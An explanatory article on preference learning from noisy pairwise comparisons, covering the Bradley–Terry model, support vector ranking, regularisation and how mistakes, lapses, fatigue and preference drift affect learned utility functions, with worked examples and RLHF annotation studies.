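# Learning human preferences from noisy pairwise comparisons: mistakes, indecision, inattention and fatigue

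## How comparisons reveal preferences, and how answers go wrong

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from their choices. It most often uses pairwise comparisons, in which a program shows a person two candidates and asks which is better. The candidates might be engineering designs, delivery routes, robot movements or chatbot replies. The program uses a series of answers to estimate a utility function, which gives each candidate a number, higher for those the person prefers. It can then rank candidates the person has never seen. Psychologists, statisticians and economists worked out most of the theory between the 1920s and the 1970s. Engineers now use preference learning to search for designs, and AI companies use it to train chatbots. In both uses, the people answering can make mistakes, hesitate, get tired or change their minds.

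### How an answer constrains a utility function

Suppose a buyer must choose one of four office chair designs that differ in cost and in a quality score out of ten.

| Design | Cost | Quality | Utility if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €400 | 6 | 4 |
| B | €600 | 8 | 5 |
| C | €800 | 9 | 5 |
| D | €1,500 | 9.5 | 2 |

Each better chair also costs more, so the ranking depends on the buyer. A simple model of the buyer's utility is the quality score minus w times the cost in hundreds of euros. The weight w is the number of quality points the buyer would give up to save €100. The program starts without a value for w, and the buyer may never have thought about it.

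The program asks about A and B, and the buyer picks B. Chair B offers two more points for another €200, so w must be less than 1. Next the buyer picks B over D, which means that 1.5 extra points are not worth €900, and w must be more than about 0.17. When the buyer then picks C over A, the upper limit falls to 0.75. Three one-letter answers have put w between 0.17 and 0.75. (The buyer's true value, which the last column of the table uses, is 0.5.)

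Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, consider problems with several such weights, for instance on price, quality and sustainability. They point out that one family of methods, which narrows the space of possible weights with every answer, as above, cannot handle mistakes. If the buyer had mistakenly picked A in the first question, w would have to exceed 1, but the later choice of C over A requires w below 0.75. No value satisfies both, so a single wrong answer can leave the program with no possible weights.

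A utility function can represent preferences over a finite set of candidates only if the preferences meet two consistency conditions, which Benavoli (2024) gives in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*. The person must never judge both that x is better than y and that y is better than x. And if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x must not be better than y. The straight-line formula for the chairs assumes much more. Battiti and Passerini (2009), in *Brain-Computer Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (BC-EMO)*, doubt that such formulas suit real decisions, partly because an improvement may matter more where a design is poor than where it is already good. Their method learns from the person's answers whether the function is straight or curved.

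### Why ask for comparisons

Defresne and colleagues consider it difficult for most people to state w directly, and *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) makes the same point about people who must trade privacy against accuracy. It also helps little to ask the buyer how much better B is than A, a question Battiti and Passerini call "in some cases inappropriate, artificial, or even impossible".

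These statements come mostly from experience, but *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports measurements from seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 people, and the researchers randomly assigned each person either to give numerical answers or to compare the same items in pairs. They then converted the numerical answers into comparisons so that they could count errors in the same way for both groups. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for numerical answers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds.

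Comparisons had a much smaller advantage in accuracy when people judged advertising taglines, the task closest to a preference, with error rates of 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores. Taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there meant disagreement between participants, some of which must be difference in taste. The evidence that comparisons are more accurate is therefore stronger for estimates of fact than for preferences, though comparing taglines was still faster than scoring them. Each comparison also carries only one bit of information, whereas a score out of 100 can carry far more. Shah and colleagues show mathematically that comparisons give the better final estimate only when the noise in each answer is low enough.

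### One decision maker, or many annotators

Researchers study this kind of learning in two settings. In interactive optimisation, one decision maker guides a search through a very large number of possible designs. Battiti and Passerini's algorithm is an early example. It evolves a population of designs, pauses while the decision maker compares some of the best, fits a utility function to the answers and uses the function to guide the next round of evolution. There are few questions because one busy person has to answer them all. The approach is still in use. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) list about twenty such algorithms published since 2003, more than half of which use pairwise comparisons, and apply their own to the crashworthiness of cars.

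The other setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many paid annotators compare pairs, a program fits a utility function to their answers, and an AI system then trains to score highly on that function, which researchers call a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each contractor task involved several hundred to several thousand pairs, at three to five seconds a pair. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores mainly because they found that people gave comparisons more consistently. With chatbots, the annotator usually reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one.

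A buyer who picks A over B and later B over A has made a mistake or changed preferences, but two annotators who disagree may both be reporting their preferences correctly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The remaining 27.4% mixes faulty answers with real differences between people, so it is not an error rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns for this reason against treating preference labels as ground truth.

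### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from imperfect answers, a program needs some assumption about how often people choose the worse candidate. Nearly all the work in both settings starts from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the utility gap, the difference in utility between the two candidates:

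P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = u(A) − u(B)

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Chairs B and C have equal utility, so the buyer picks each with probability 0.50. B's utility is 1 higher than A's, so the buyer picks B over A with probability 0.73. B's utility is 3 higher than D's, which raises the probability to 0.95, but the buyer still picks D about one time in twenty. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

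The model also has a psychological interpretation, which Benavoli calls random utility. Each time the buyer looks at a chair, they perceive its true utility plus a random error, and they pick whichever chair seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities exactly match the Bradley–Terry formula. Errors from an ordinary bell curve give the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

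The size of the random error in the formula sets the unit of utility. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated decision makers, makes this explicit by multiplying utilities by a "rationality constant". When the constant is zero, the simulated person picks either candidate with equal probability, and as it grows, the person picks the better one more reliably. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Adding ten to the utility of every chair changes no probability, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a reward model does not measure anything on an absolute scale.

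Fitting the model means finding the utility function under which the recorded answers are most probable. A slip no longer ruins the estimate, because the model treats it as unlikely rather than impossible. With w at 0.5, for example, the choice of A over B has probability 0.27. Many programs also add regularisation, a penalty on complex or extreme models, so that the fitted model doesn't have to match every answer.

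Errors of this kind help show how much better one chair is than the other. A buyer who never erred would pick B over A every time, whether B was slightly better or far better, so repeating the question would not reveal the size of the gap. If a buyer picks B in 73 cases out of 100, the formula gives a gap of 1. This inference holds only if wrong answers occur with the probabilities given by the formula. When a buyer picks the worse chair for another reason, such as not looking, the program treats the answer as evidence that the two chairs are close in value.

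### Six kinds of faulty answer

The program records only which candidate the person chose, so several kinds of failure can produce the same record. Some become more common as the utility gap narrows, some become more common as time passes, and some occur at a rate that depends on neither.

| Kind | Example with the chairs | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The buyer likes B better than A, misjudges the pair and picks A | Utility gap; accidental slips depend on neither |
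| Indecision | B and C seem equally good, but the buyer has to name one | Utility gap, and conflict between attributes |
| Lapse | The buyer clicks without looking | Neither |
| Non-attitude | The buyer has no view on two styles of castor and names one anyway | Neither |
| Fatigue | After 200 pairs, the buyer errs on pairs that were easy at the start | Time |
| Preference drift | Having seen what €800 buys, the buyer comes to care more about quality | Time |

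A mistake reverses a preference that the person really holds. The Bradley–Terry model describes misjudgements, which it treats as more likely when the two options are close in value, and data from annotators fit that general pattern. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators chose the better of two summaries, and researchers judged some of the same pairs. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Both skill and difficulty changed between those two figures, so difficulty alone does not explain the whole difference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) isolates difficulty a little better. It reports that annotators who understood the task in the same way still disagreed considerably, and that similar outputs were especially troublesome. Chatbot companies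 routinely ask for judgements between similar outputs, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered a user two replies with almost the same content. A slip of the finger, by contrast, can happen on any pair, and Lee and colleagues simulate it separately by reversing one answer in ten.

Undecided people seem to lean toward one option when they have to choose. If indecision were only the extreme case of a narrow gap, their choices would be random. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 15 hypothetical questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose. Another group of 62 could instead say "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers. Splitting those 275 evenly would give the more popular patients 77% of the votes. In the group that had to choose,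 those patients received 83%, as if about seven in ten of the undecided answers had gone to them.

So the undecided people were mostly not choosing between options they valued equally. A small difference in utility could explain that result, but McElfresh and colleagues describe other reasons for indecision. Both options may be unacceptable, or both very attractive, or each may be better in some respect that the person is unwilling to trade away. The last reason could apply to the chairs if the buyer has a firm budget and a bad back. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors separate answers for "equally good" and "unable to compare", and dropped the incomparable pairs from the data.

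When someone lapses, their answer doesn't depend on the candidates, so it is as likely to be wrong when one candidate is far better as when the two are close. To allow for lapses, Christiano and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be wrong, so people would choose a terrible candidate over an excellent one about 5% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely example of a lapse in repeated ratings of chatbot replies. One person gave a score of 47, and later 1, to a reply that merely echoed the prompt, probably because they had not read it properly the first time.

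A non-attitude is harder to spot, because the person may be paying full attention. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Although these were ratings, comparisons present the same difficulty, because a person with no preference has no utility gap for the answers to reflect. If such answers are random, the Bradley–Terry model treats the candidates as equal, which does little harm, but if the person tends to name whichever option comes first, the model represents the effect of presentation order as a preference.

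Fatigue raises the rates of mistakes and lapses as a session goes on, because a tired person misjudges more pairs and stops reading some of them. The danger is greater in RLHF, where the experiments by Christiano and colleagues each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, though those figures do not show that anyone tired. Preference drift involves no error, since each answer was right when the person gave it. Battiti and Passerini expect drift because people discover what is possible while they compare. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) includes a simulated person who switches part-way through to judging by a single feature, and *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (2024) varies the severity of the drift in its simulations.

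Fatigue and drift both make late answers conflict with early ones. The early answers deserve more trust if the buyer is tired, but the late ones deserve more if the buyer's w has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so that C is now clearly ahead of B. Comparing the late answers with each other can help distinguish the two cases, because they should be consistent under the new w after a change of mind but will tend to contradict one another if the buyer is tired.

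## How a regularised learner handles contradictory answers

### When every answer is final

Many programs treat each answer as a hard constraint, which permanently rules out every utility function that disagrees with it. When contradictory answers leave no possible weights, as with the chairs, the program can at least detect that something has gone wrong. But a mistake can also lead to a bad recommendation without causing a contradiction. If the chair buyer begins by mistakenly picking A over B, every remaining w makes A the best of the four chairs, so the program stops after one question and recommends A, although the buyer would be happier with B or C.

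Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, measured how often this happens. They tested programs that chose among 1,000 candidates for 100 simulated decision makers, who answered each question wrongly with probability 10%. One program used hard constraints and minimax regret, recommending the candidate with the smallest worst-case shortfall across all the utility functions still allowed. When candidates had three attributes, it asked about 4.6 questions on average and found the decision maker's best candidate in 60% of runs. With six attributes, it asked about 16.7 questions and found the best candidate in 28% of runs. The chances of answering that many questions without an error are about 62% and 17% respectively, so the program did little better than if a single wrong answer had always made it fail.

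The same researchers tried a simple alternative that counts how many answers each possible set of weights contradicts and keeps every set within two of the lowest count. This program and another that maintained a probability for each set of weights both found the best candidate in 97% to 100% of runs, but each needed at least twice as many questions as the hard-constraint program.

Battiti and Passerini describe one attempt to repair hard constraints, a method by Phelps and Köksalan that deletes the oldest answers, one at a time, until the rest are compatible. This works if the mistake came early, but if it came last, the method discards good answers and keeps the bad one. It also doesn't help the buyer who receives a recommendation after one question.

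Another way to handle contradictory answers is to give every constraint a fixed tolerance. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that begins with up to 30 questions of this kind. When a person prefers x to y, the program requires only that y's utility exceed x's by at most a margin δ. If every answer is right to within δ, the constraints never rule out the true weights.

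Zilberstein and colleagues used the program to ask 26 people how a heart transplant system should trade off six outcomes, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. They then checked the fitted utilities against each person's answers to ten random comparisons. The utilities matched 80% of the answers that expressed a preference and contradicted 6.4% by more than 0.1, on a scale where the six weights add up to one. Some of these contradictions reflect badly fitted weights rather than people's mistakes, and the random pairs were less evenly matched than the pairs the program chooses. But the figures suggest that a tolerance would have to be very wide to cover every answer, which would make the correct answers less informative too.

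### Support vector ranking

Support vector ranking gives each answer its own tolerance and penalises its use. Battiti and Passerini chose it for their interactive algorithm because it can cope with imprecise and contradictory feedback. In *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) make the stronger claim that regularised learning makes their program robust to occasional inattention, very similar candidates and fatigue. How far that is true depends on the details of the method.

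The first step is to turn each answer into a difference vector. Write each chair as a pair of numbers, its quality and its cost in hundreds of euros, so that B is (8, 6) and A is (6, 4). Utility is a weighted sum of the two:

U(z) = w · z = w₁ × quality + w₂ × cost

Choosing B over A means that U(B) − U(A) is positive, or w · (2, 2) > 0. The vector (2, 2) is the preferred chair's features minus the rejected chair's, and it is all the learner uses from the answer. Choosing B over D gives (−1.5, −9), and choosing C over A gives (3, 4).

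Many weight vectors w satisfy these three conditions, and doubling any one of them gives another. The method therefore requires a margin, w · d ≥ 1 for every difference vector d, and chooses the qualifying w with the smallest ½‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This choice leaves the widest gap between the difference vectors and the boundary at which an answer would reverse.

For the three chair answers, the solution is w = (0.73, −0.23), which makes €100 worth 0.32 quality points. The answers alone allowed any value from 0.17 to 0.75, and the true value was 0.5. The margin rule determines which value in that range results, and the result would change if the program measured cost in single euros.

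A contradictory answer would make these requirements impossible to meet, so the method adds a slack variable ξ for each answer:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

When an answer has zero slack, the fitted function ranks the pair as the person did, by at least the full margin. Slack between 0 and 1 means that it ranks the pair the same way but by less than the full margin, and slack above 1 means that it ranks the pair the opposite way. The smallest slack that satisfies the constraint is max(0, 1 − w · d), called the hinge loss, which grows linearly with the size of the contradiction, without limit.

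The penalty weight C determines how heavily slack is penalised. With a large C, the learner uses large weights, and in richer models complicated functions, to match nearly every answer. Reducing C keeps the function simple but leaves some answers unmatched. Battiti and Passerini recommend a smaller C for noisier data, although they assumed no noise and fixed C at 100 when testing their algorithm, BC-EMO.

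The solution has the form w = Σ αᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the difference vector for answer i and its multiplier αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Answers that exceed their margin get a multiplier of zero, so only the rest, the support vectors, determine the fit. C caps each answer's multiplier but not the length of its difference vector.

So far the utility function has been a straight line in each attribute. To learn a curved one, the method replaces the products between candidates with a kernel, a formula for how similar two candidates are. The utility of a new chair becomes a weighted sum of its similarities to the chairs already compared. A polynomial kernel can represent interactions between attributes, as when a buyer minds a high price less if quality is high. A Gaussian kernel, in which similarity decreases with distance, can approximate any continuous function given enough answers.

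The kernel and C are usually chosen by cross-validation. The program splits the answers into groups, fits the model on all but one group, checks its predictions on the group left out, and repeats this for each group. It keeps the settings that predict best. Campigotto (2010), in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, selects both settings this way. Campigotto and colleagues set C to 1 for the first fit, which uses only two comparisons, and tune it from then on.

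The method adds a constraint only when the person ranks one candidate above the other, so it ignores a buyer's answer that B and C are equal. This discards useful information here, because B and C are equal only if w is exactly 0.5. Zilberstein and colleagues use such answers by requiring the two utilities to lie within δ of each other.

### The penalty as a prior belief

The Bradley–Terry model leads to a similar formula by another route. Taking the logarithm of the probability of the recorded answers, reversing its sign and adding a penalty gives:

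minimise Σ log(1 + e^(−w · dᵢ)) + ½λ‖w‖²

The logarithmic term is similar to the hinge loss, but smooth. It is close to zero when the fitted function strongly agrees with an answer, and it rises almost linearly when the function strongly disagrees. A large λ has the same effect as a small C.

The penalty in this formula is equivalent to assuming, before any questions are asked, that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/λ. The weights that minimise the formula are then the most probable ones given that assumption and the answers. A strong penalty amounts to a firm prior belief that the person cares only mildly about each attribute.

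A penalty is often necessary even when the answers contain no errors. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018) point out in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* that when a model gives each candidate its own utility, an unpenalised fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every candidate to every other. No chair has beaten B, so the fit keeps improving as B's utility rises without limit. A perfectly consistent buyer always causes this problem, and a prior prevents it.

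According to Ragain and colleagues, when the unpenalised fit exists, its estimates are right on average if the model is right, but they vary widely when there are few comparisons. Pulling them towards a prior mean introduces a small bias but makes them vary less. In data from online surveys and several sports, these less variable estimates predicted unseen comparisons better.

Campigotto and colleagues use a penalty suited to people who care about only a few things. Their example is a house-hunter with eleven attributes to consider, from crime rate to distance from the metro, plus logical combinations of them. They replace ½‖w‖² with the 1-norm ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and also square each slack. The pull of ½‖w‖² on a weight weakens as the weight shrinks, which leaves many weights small but not zero. The pull of the 1-norm stays constant, so a weight that does little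 to explain the answers drops to exactly zero. This protects against overfitting when an irrelevant attribute, such as distance from downtown, happens to explain one odd answer.

### Seven answers, one of them wrong

An example with one attribute shows what these penalties can and cannot do. Suppose utility is w times the attribute and the person prefers more of it, so w should be positive. In six comparisons, the candidates differ by 1 unit and the person picks the one with more. In a seventh, the person mistakenly picks the one with less.

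Suppose first that the seventh pair also differs by 1 unit. The support vector objective is

½w² + C [6 max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + w)]

Near w = 0 no answer has its full margin, so each one pulls w in its own direction with a force of C times the difference between its candidates. Together, the six correct answers pull upwards with force 6C, while the mistake pulls downwards with force C and the penalty resists with force w. The forces balance at w = 5C, unless w first reaches 1, where the six correct answers have their full margin and stop pulling. So w = min(5C, 1), which has the right sign for every C.

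If the seventh pair instead differs by 10 units, the last term becomes max(0, 1 + 10w), and the mistake pulls w down with force 10C. The net force is 4C in the wrong direction. w falls to −4C, but no lower than −0.1, where the mistaken answer has its full margin, so w = max(−4C, −0.1). The fitted function now gives higher scores to options with less of the attribute, which agrees with the mistaken answer and contradicts the other six.

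| Method | w if the mistaken pair differs by 1 unit | w if it differs by 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector, C = 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Support vector, C = 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Support vector, C = 100 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Bradley–Terry, no penalty | 1.79 | −0.08 |
| Bradley–Terry, prior variance 1 | 0.95 | −0.08 |
| 1-norm with squared slack, C = 1 | 0.64 | −0.03 |

The unpenalised Bradley–Terry fit also fails, so the hinge loss is not the cause. With w = 1, the model gives a probability of about one in 22,000 to picking the worse of two candidates 10 units apart. With w = −0.08, each of the six correct answers has a probability near one half, and the mistake is fairly likely. The seven answers together are about 1,200 times as probable under this wrong weight as under w = 1.

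In this example the sign flips once the mistaken pair differs by more than 6 units, the total of all the correct differences. Regularised learning therefore tolerates mistakes from misjudgement or indecision on close pairs well, because each one has little effect. But a single lapse or slip of the finger on a pair whose candidates are far apart can outweigh many correct answers. The claim by Campigotto and colleagues is thus sound for very similar candidates and much weaker for inattention.

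Counting contradictions gives w the right sign in both cases, since any positive w contradicts one answer and any negative w contradicts six. But a count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for an efficient algorithm to follow, and Escamocher and colleagues, who used this method, had to search through thousands of randomly drawn sets of weights. A likelihood that allows for lapses also limits the effect of a wrong answer, because it never gives one a probability near zero.

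### Why tuning C does not help

The weight, max(−4C, −0.1), is negative for every positive C. The penalty has zero slope at w = 0, so it can limit how far the answers move w from there but cannot change the direction. The 1-norm can hold w at exactly zero, as it does here when C is at most 1/8, but it cannot make w positive either.

A prior centred somewhere other than zero can give the weight the right sign even when the answers point the other way. In the Bradley–Terry fit, a normal prior centred on 1 gives a positive weight if its variance is below 0.5. The right sign then comes from what the designer already believed about the attribute.

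No value of C works well here, so cross-validation cannot find one. Leaving out one of the six correct answers still gives a negative w, which predicts the missing answer wrongly. Leaving out the mistake gives a positive w, which fails to predict the mistake. The score is therefore zero out of seven for every C. Such a low score should alarm whoever is running the program, but it gives no reason to prefer one setting to another.

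The outlook is better with more attributes and more answers. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove that under a strong enough squared penalty, a support vector fit points in the same direction as the average of the examples, each multiplied by the sign of its label. For comparisons, this is the average difference vector. Beyond that strength, changing the penalty affects the size of the scores but "not their sign". The three also show that random errors do little harm to this average. If each answer has the same chance ρ of being reversed, the average is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ and keeps its direction.

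That guarantee applies to averages over many answers. It holds because correct answers on lopsided pairs eventually outweigh mistakes on equally lopsided pairs. The seven-answer example had only one lopsided pair, and a single decision maker who answers twenty questions may well see too few for this to happen.

With a weak penalty, a learner may fit a poor rule even with unlimited data. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate their 2010 theorem about a broad family of smooth convex losses, which includes the logistic loss. For any such loss and any rate of random reversals between zero and one half, there is a problem with three distinct examples that a straight-line rule could classify perfectly, yet the fitted rule gets half the cases wrong. Van Rooyen and colleagues ran a problem of this type with 800 training examples and almost no penalty. The hinge loss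 gave an average error of 15% when 10% of the labels were reversed and 42% when 40% were reversed. The averaging rule, which is equivalent to a very strong penalty, made no errors at either rate. A 1-norm penalty does not give the same protection.

A very small C can also cause errors. Long and Servedio describe a problem in which averaging gets half the cases wrong even though every label is correct, because long vectors dominate the average and the fitted rule misclassifies the short ones. For preferences, this means that a small C can sacrifice a person's accurate answers about close pairs to their answers about lopsided ones. A larger C respects these fine distinctions but protects less against random reversals, and no single value is certain to do both.

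Limiting the length of the difference vectors addresses the problem more directly. The program built by Zilberstein and colleagues begins with pairs that are a set distance apart and equal in utility according to its current estimate, so their difference vectors are similar in length. Unlike linear and polynomial kernels, a Gaussian kernel also limits this length, to at most √2 however far apart the candidates are.

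### Errors that agree with one another

Another weakness of cross-validation is that it checks predictions against the person's recorded answers, including their mistakes. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) distinguishes these noisy answers from the choices the person would make under their true utility, and the aim is to predict those choices.

Scoring models against recorded answers instead of true preferences does little harm when errors are random. If 10% of answers are reversed regardless of the pair, a perfect model matches 90% of the recorded answers and a model that is right 80% of the time matches 74%. The better model still scores higher, so cross-validation picks it if there are enough answers.

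Errors that follow a pattern are a serious problem because the learner may not detect them. Suppose the buyer reads the chairs' quality scores as marks out of 20 instead of 10. Every chair seems half as good as it is, so the buyer chooses as if w were 1 instead of 0.5. They pick A over C, for instance, although C is worth more to them. These answers never contradict one another, so the learner can match them all without any slack. The held-out answers contain the same misreading, so the learner's predictions also look excellent in cross-validation.

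A penalty guards against fitting chance patterns in a small sample, but this error is not due to chance. Asking more questions would not expose it either, because the answers' combined influence on the fit grows with their number while the penalty stays the same. After a thousand comparisons, the fit would settle firmly on a weight of 1.

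## What each kind of error does to the estimate, in theory

### Mistakes at a constant rate

Unlike a misreading that affects every answer, random mistakes largely average out. Suppose a buyer favours one chair over another with probability p and then, with probability e, presses the wrong button. The program records the first chair if the buyer favours it and presses the right button, or favours the other and presses the wrong one:

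recorded probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If a buyer prefers a given chair with probability p, and each answer is recorded wrongly with probability e, the probability that the recorded answer is that chair differs from one half by (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Mistakes therefore shrink every probability's distance from one half by the same factor. As long as e is below one half, the chair that the buyer usually prefers still wins most of the recorded answers. When e is exactly one half, the answers contain no information, and when e is above one half, the wrong chair wins most of them.

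Because of these mistakes, the buyer has to answer more questions. A program can detect a preference once the winning share differs from one half by clearly more than chance would explain, and chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. When a fraction e of the answers are mistakes, the difference is only 1 − 2e times as large, so the program needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers to detect it. That is about 1.6 times as many when 10% of answers are mistakes, 6.25 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%.

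The same factor appears in a theorem in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) about a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. If a known share e of the answers is reversed at random, the paper's version of the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to reach a given quality. The proof assumes a simplified language model whose scores are linear in fixed features, and comparisons that vary enough in every feature.

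Mistakes preserve the order of the chairs but not the sizes of the gaps. With e at 0.1, a program that fits the plain Bradley–Terry model to a very large number of answers would infer these gaps:

| Pair | True gap | Probability without mistakes | Recorded probability | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| A over D | 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| B over D | 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.83 |

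Large gaps shrink most, because the recorded probability cannot exceed 0.9, so no gap can look larger than 2.2. The inferred gaps also don't add up, because 0.78 and 1.42 sum to 2.20, but the combined gap is inferred to be 1.83. If the program fitted its weights for quality and cost to the first and last rows, it would value €100 at 0.45 quality points instead of 0.5, and more answers to the same two questions would not correct this.

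If e is known, a program can remove the bias by using the probability of the recorded answer, allowing for mistakes, in its likelihood. Chowdhury and colleagues instead correct the loss. They multiply the loss for the recorded answer by 1 − e, subtract e times the loss for the opposite answer, and divide the result by 1 − 2e. When this corrected loss is averaged over possible mistakes, the two terms for the wrong answer cancel, which leaves the loss that the true answer would have given. Their theory assumes that e is known, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation.

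### Lapses, and the seven answers again

When someone lapses, the answer is a coin flip. If this happens with probability a, the recorded probability is

a/2 + (1 − a)p

This is the formula for mistakes with e equal to a/2, because half of all coin flips agree with the person's preference. The 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed is therefore equivalent to a 5% mistake rate, and increases the number of answers needed by about 23%. No one can tell from the records whether a person slipped on 5% of the questions or ignored 10% of them.

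Other researchers reached the same formula for different reasons. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use it because language models sometimes decline to choose between two options and say they are picking at random. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, account for bored website users by adding a constant ε to the normalised utility of each option, which gives a choice probability of (p + ε)/(1 + 2ε). The lapse rate is therefore 2ε/(1 + 2ε), so a user with ε = 0.5 answers half the questions at random.

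Putting lapses into the likelihood gives the weight w the right sign for the seven answers, where one mistake on a pair 10 units apart had outweighed six correct answers on pairs 1 unit apart. With a at 0.1, every answer has a probability between 0.05 and 0.95. As w grows, the probability of each correct answer approaches 0.95 and that of the mistake approaches 0.05. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of all seven answers together, approaches 6 ln 0.95 + ln 0.05, or about −3.3. The best negative weight reaches only −4.8. The mistake can now lower the log-likelihood by at most 3, whereas in the plain Bradley–Terry model it lowers it by 10 when w is 1.

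However, getting the right sign depends on the search method and the prior. The log-likelihood now has a peak on the negative side, a dip, and then a long climb on the positive side. A program that starts at w = 0 and moves uphill ends up at the negative peak, because at w = 0 the lopsided answer still affects the slope more than the other six combined. The program therefore has to search both sides. A strong penalty on large weights also brings back the wrong sign, since the right answer requires a large weight. With a normal prior of variance 1, the negative peak is still higher than the positive one, but with variance 4 the positive peak is higher. Averaging over all weights in proportion to their probability favours the right sign by about two to one, even with variance 1.

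With e at 0.05, the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues moves the fitted weight slightly further in the wrong direction here, from −0.08 to −0.09. Their correction makes the program respond more strongly to every answer, including the reversed ones, and relies on correct answers outnumbering reversed ones. It is right on average over many sets of answers, but it can be wrong for a buyer who has given only seven answers.

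### Fatigue: when to stop and how to weight

A person's mistake rate, e, rises during the session as they tire. Call s = 1 − 2e the reliability of an answer, so that s is 1 for someone who never makes a mistake and 0 for someone who answers at random. The simplest case is a long series of comparisons between candidates of nearly equal utility, made to find out which is better.

Score each answer +1 if it favours the better candidate and −1 if it favours the worse one. The expected total is proportional to the sum of the reliabilities, while the random variation in the total is close to √n after n answers. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

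strength ∝ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / √n

One more answer with reliability s increases the sum by a fraction s/(n × average reliability) and √n by a fraction of about 1/(2n). The ratio of the sum to √n rises only if the first fraction is larger, so s must exceed half the average reliability so far. Below that level, an extra answer makes the estimate worse, even though the person is still right more often than wrong.

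Suppose reliability starts at 0.9, which corresponds to a mistake rate of 5%, and falls by 0.01 with every query. After 60 queries the average reliability is 0.605, and half of that is just over 0.30. The sixtieth answer has a reliability of 0.31, slightly above this threshold, so it still helps a little. The next has a reliability of 0.30, slightly below it, so it weakens the evidence even though its mistake rate is only 35%. If the program continues to query 90, where the answers are almost random, the evidence is no stronger than it was after query 35.

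The harm comes from counting every answer equally. If the program instead weights each answer in proportion to its reliability, which is the best choice for close comparisons, the strength of the evidence is proportional to √(s₁² + … + sₙ²). Every answer with nonzero reliability increases that sum, so extra answers never hurt. In the example, 90 weighted answers contain about an eighth more information than 60 equally weighted ones. Most of this gain comes from better use of the first 60, since the last 30 add only 4% to the weighted total. Stopping after 60 answers is therefore nearly as good as weighting all 90, and the buyer has 30 fewer questions to answer.

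Both results have precedents in the study of data from sources of unequal quality. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005), in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, work out which sources a learner should use when each has its own error rate, both for estimating the bias of a coin and for learning to classify from mislabelled examples. For classification, they take the sources in order of increasing noise and calculate when to stop. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2014), in *Learning from Data with Heterogeneous Noise using SGD*, keep all the data but change the learning rate, which controls how far a program adjusts its weights after each example. In their experiments, there was very often a learning rate at which noisy data helped.

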